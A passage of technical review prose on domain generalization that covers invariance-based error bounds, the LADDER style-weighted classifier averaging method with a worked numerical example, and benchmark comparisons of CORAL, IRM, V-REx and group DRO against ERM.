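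Their own bound adds a separate term for the sampling of domains. It depends on the curvature of the feature space and on a measure of invariance, 1/√v. For each domain, the ratio of its feature distribution to the average distribution has a mean squared deviation from 1, and v is the largest of these deviations. The measure has the same weakness as feature matching without labels. In Colored MNIST, half of the images in every domain are red, so v is zero for colour and colour counts as perfectly invariant. The theory excludes this case by assuming that the relation between label and features never changes.

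### Reweighting in place of invariance

LADDER, the method of Jiang and colleagues, drops the assumption that one predictor suits every domain. It learns one set of features for predicting the label and another for describing a domain's style, such as lighting or habitat. It then fits a separate classifier for each training domain. At test time it measures the Wasserstein distance d_e between the style of the test inputs and that of each training domain, and averages the outputs of the K nearest domains' classifiers with weights proportional to

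exp(−d_e/τ),

where τ controls how quickly the weights fall with distance.

For example, suppose the right prediction is (1 + c)·X, where X has variance 1 and c varies by domain. The training domains have c = 0, 1 and 2, and the test domain has c = 1.8. A fixed rule with c = 1 has an excess squared error of 0.64. If the difference in style equals the difference in c, LADDER with K = 2 and τ = 0.5 gives a weight of 0.23 to the domain with c = 1 and 0.77 to the domain with c = 2. Its excess squared error is about 0.001.

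The method assumes that domains with similar styles have similar prediction rules and that the training domains cover the range of styles. Part of its error bound scales as (K/E)^(1/d), where E is the number of training domains and d is the dimension of the space of styles. If d is 5 and K is fixed, halving that part takes 32 times as many training domains.

On FMoW, LADDER beat ERM by 3.5 points, but a version that weighted all training domains equally gained 3.0 points. Most of the improvement came from the features and the averaging of classifiers. LADDER trains those features with a gradient-reversal penalty, so the result is not evidence against penalties. The weights mattered much more on iWildCam, where accuracy was 61.7% with LADDER's weights and 44.4% with equal weights. ARM-CML, which adapts its predictions to unlabelled test inputs, did better than LADDER on rare species.

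### Where penalties do win

CORAL has the most consistent advantage in DomainBed. It beat ERM by 1.1 to 1.5 points on Office-Home and by 0.5 to 1.1 points on DomainNet under all three rules for selecting settings. Domain-adversarial networks beat ERM on VLCS by 0.9 to 2.3 points under the same rules. DomainBed compared eight alternatives to ERM on seven datasets, so some of these small advantages could be due to chance.

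The large gains come from tasks where a shortcut fails badly. In the original Colored MNIST test with oracle selection, accuracy was 30.0% for ERM, 37.4% for group DRO, 50.2% for the MMD penalty and 65.2% for IRM. On Bellot and van der Schaar's pneumonia task, V-REx beat ERM by 5 points and their own penalty beat ERM by 10. In Ibrahim and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, adding V-REx raised accuracy against all attacks together by 9 points.

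Group DRO also kept its 10-point advantage on MultiNLI when Idrissi and colleagues carefully tuned ERM, but they chose the settings using group labels, which can be used to detect when a shortcut fails.
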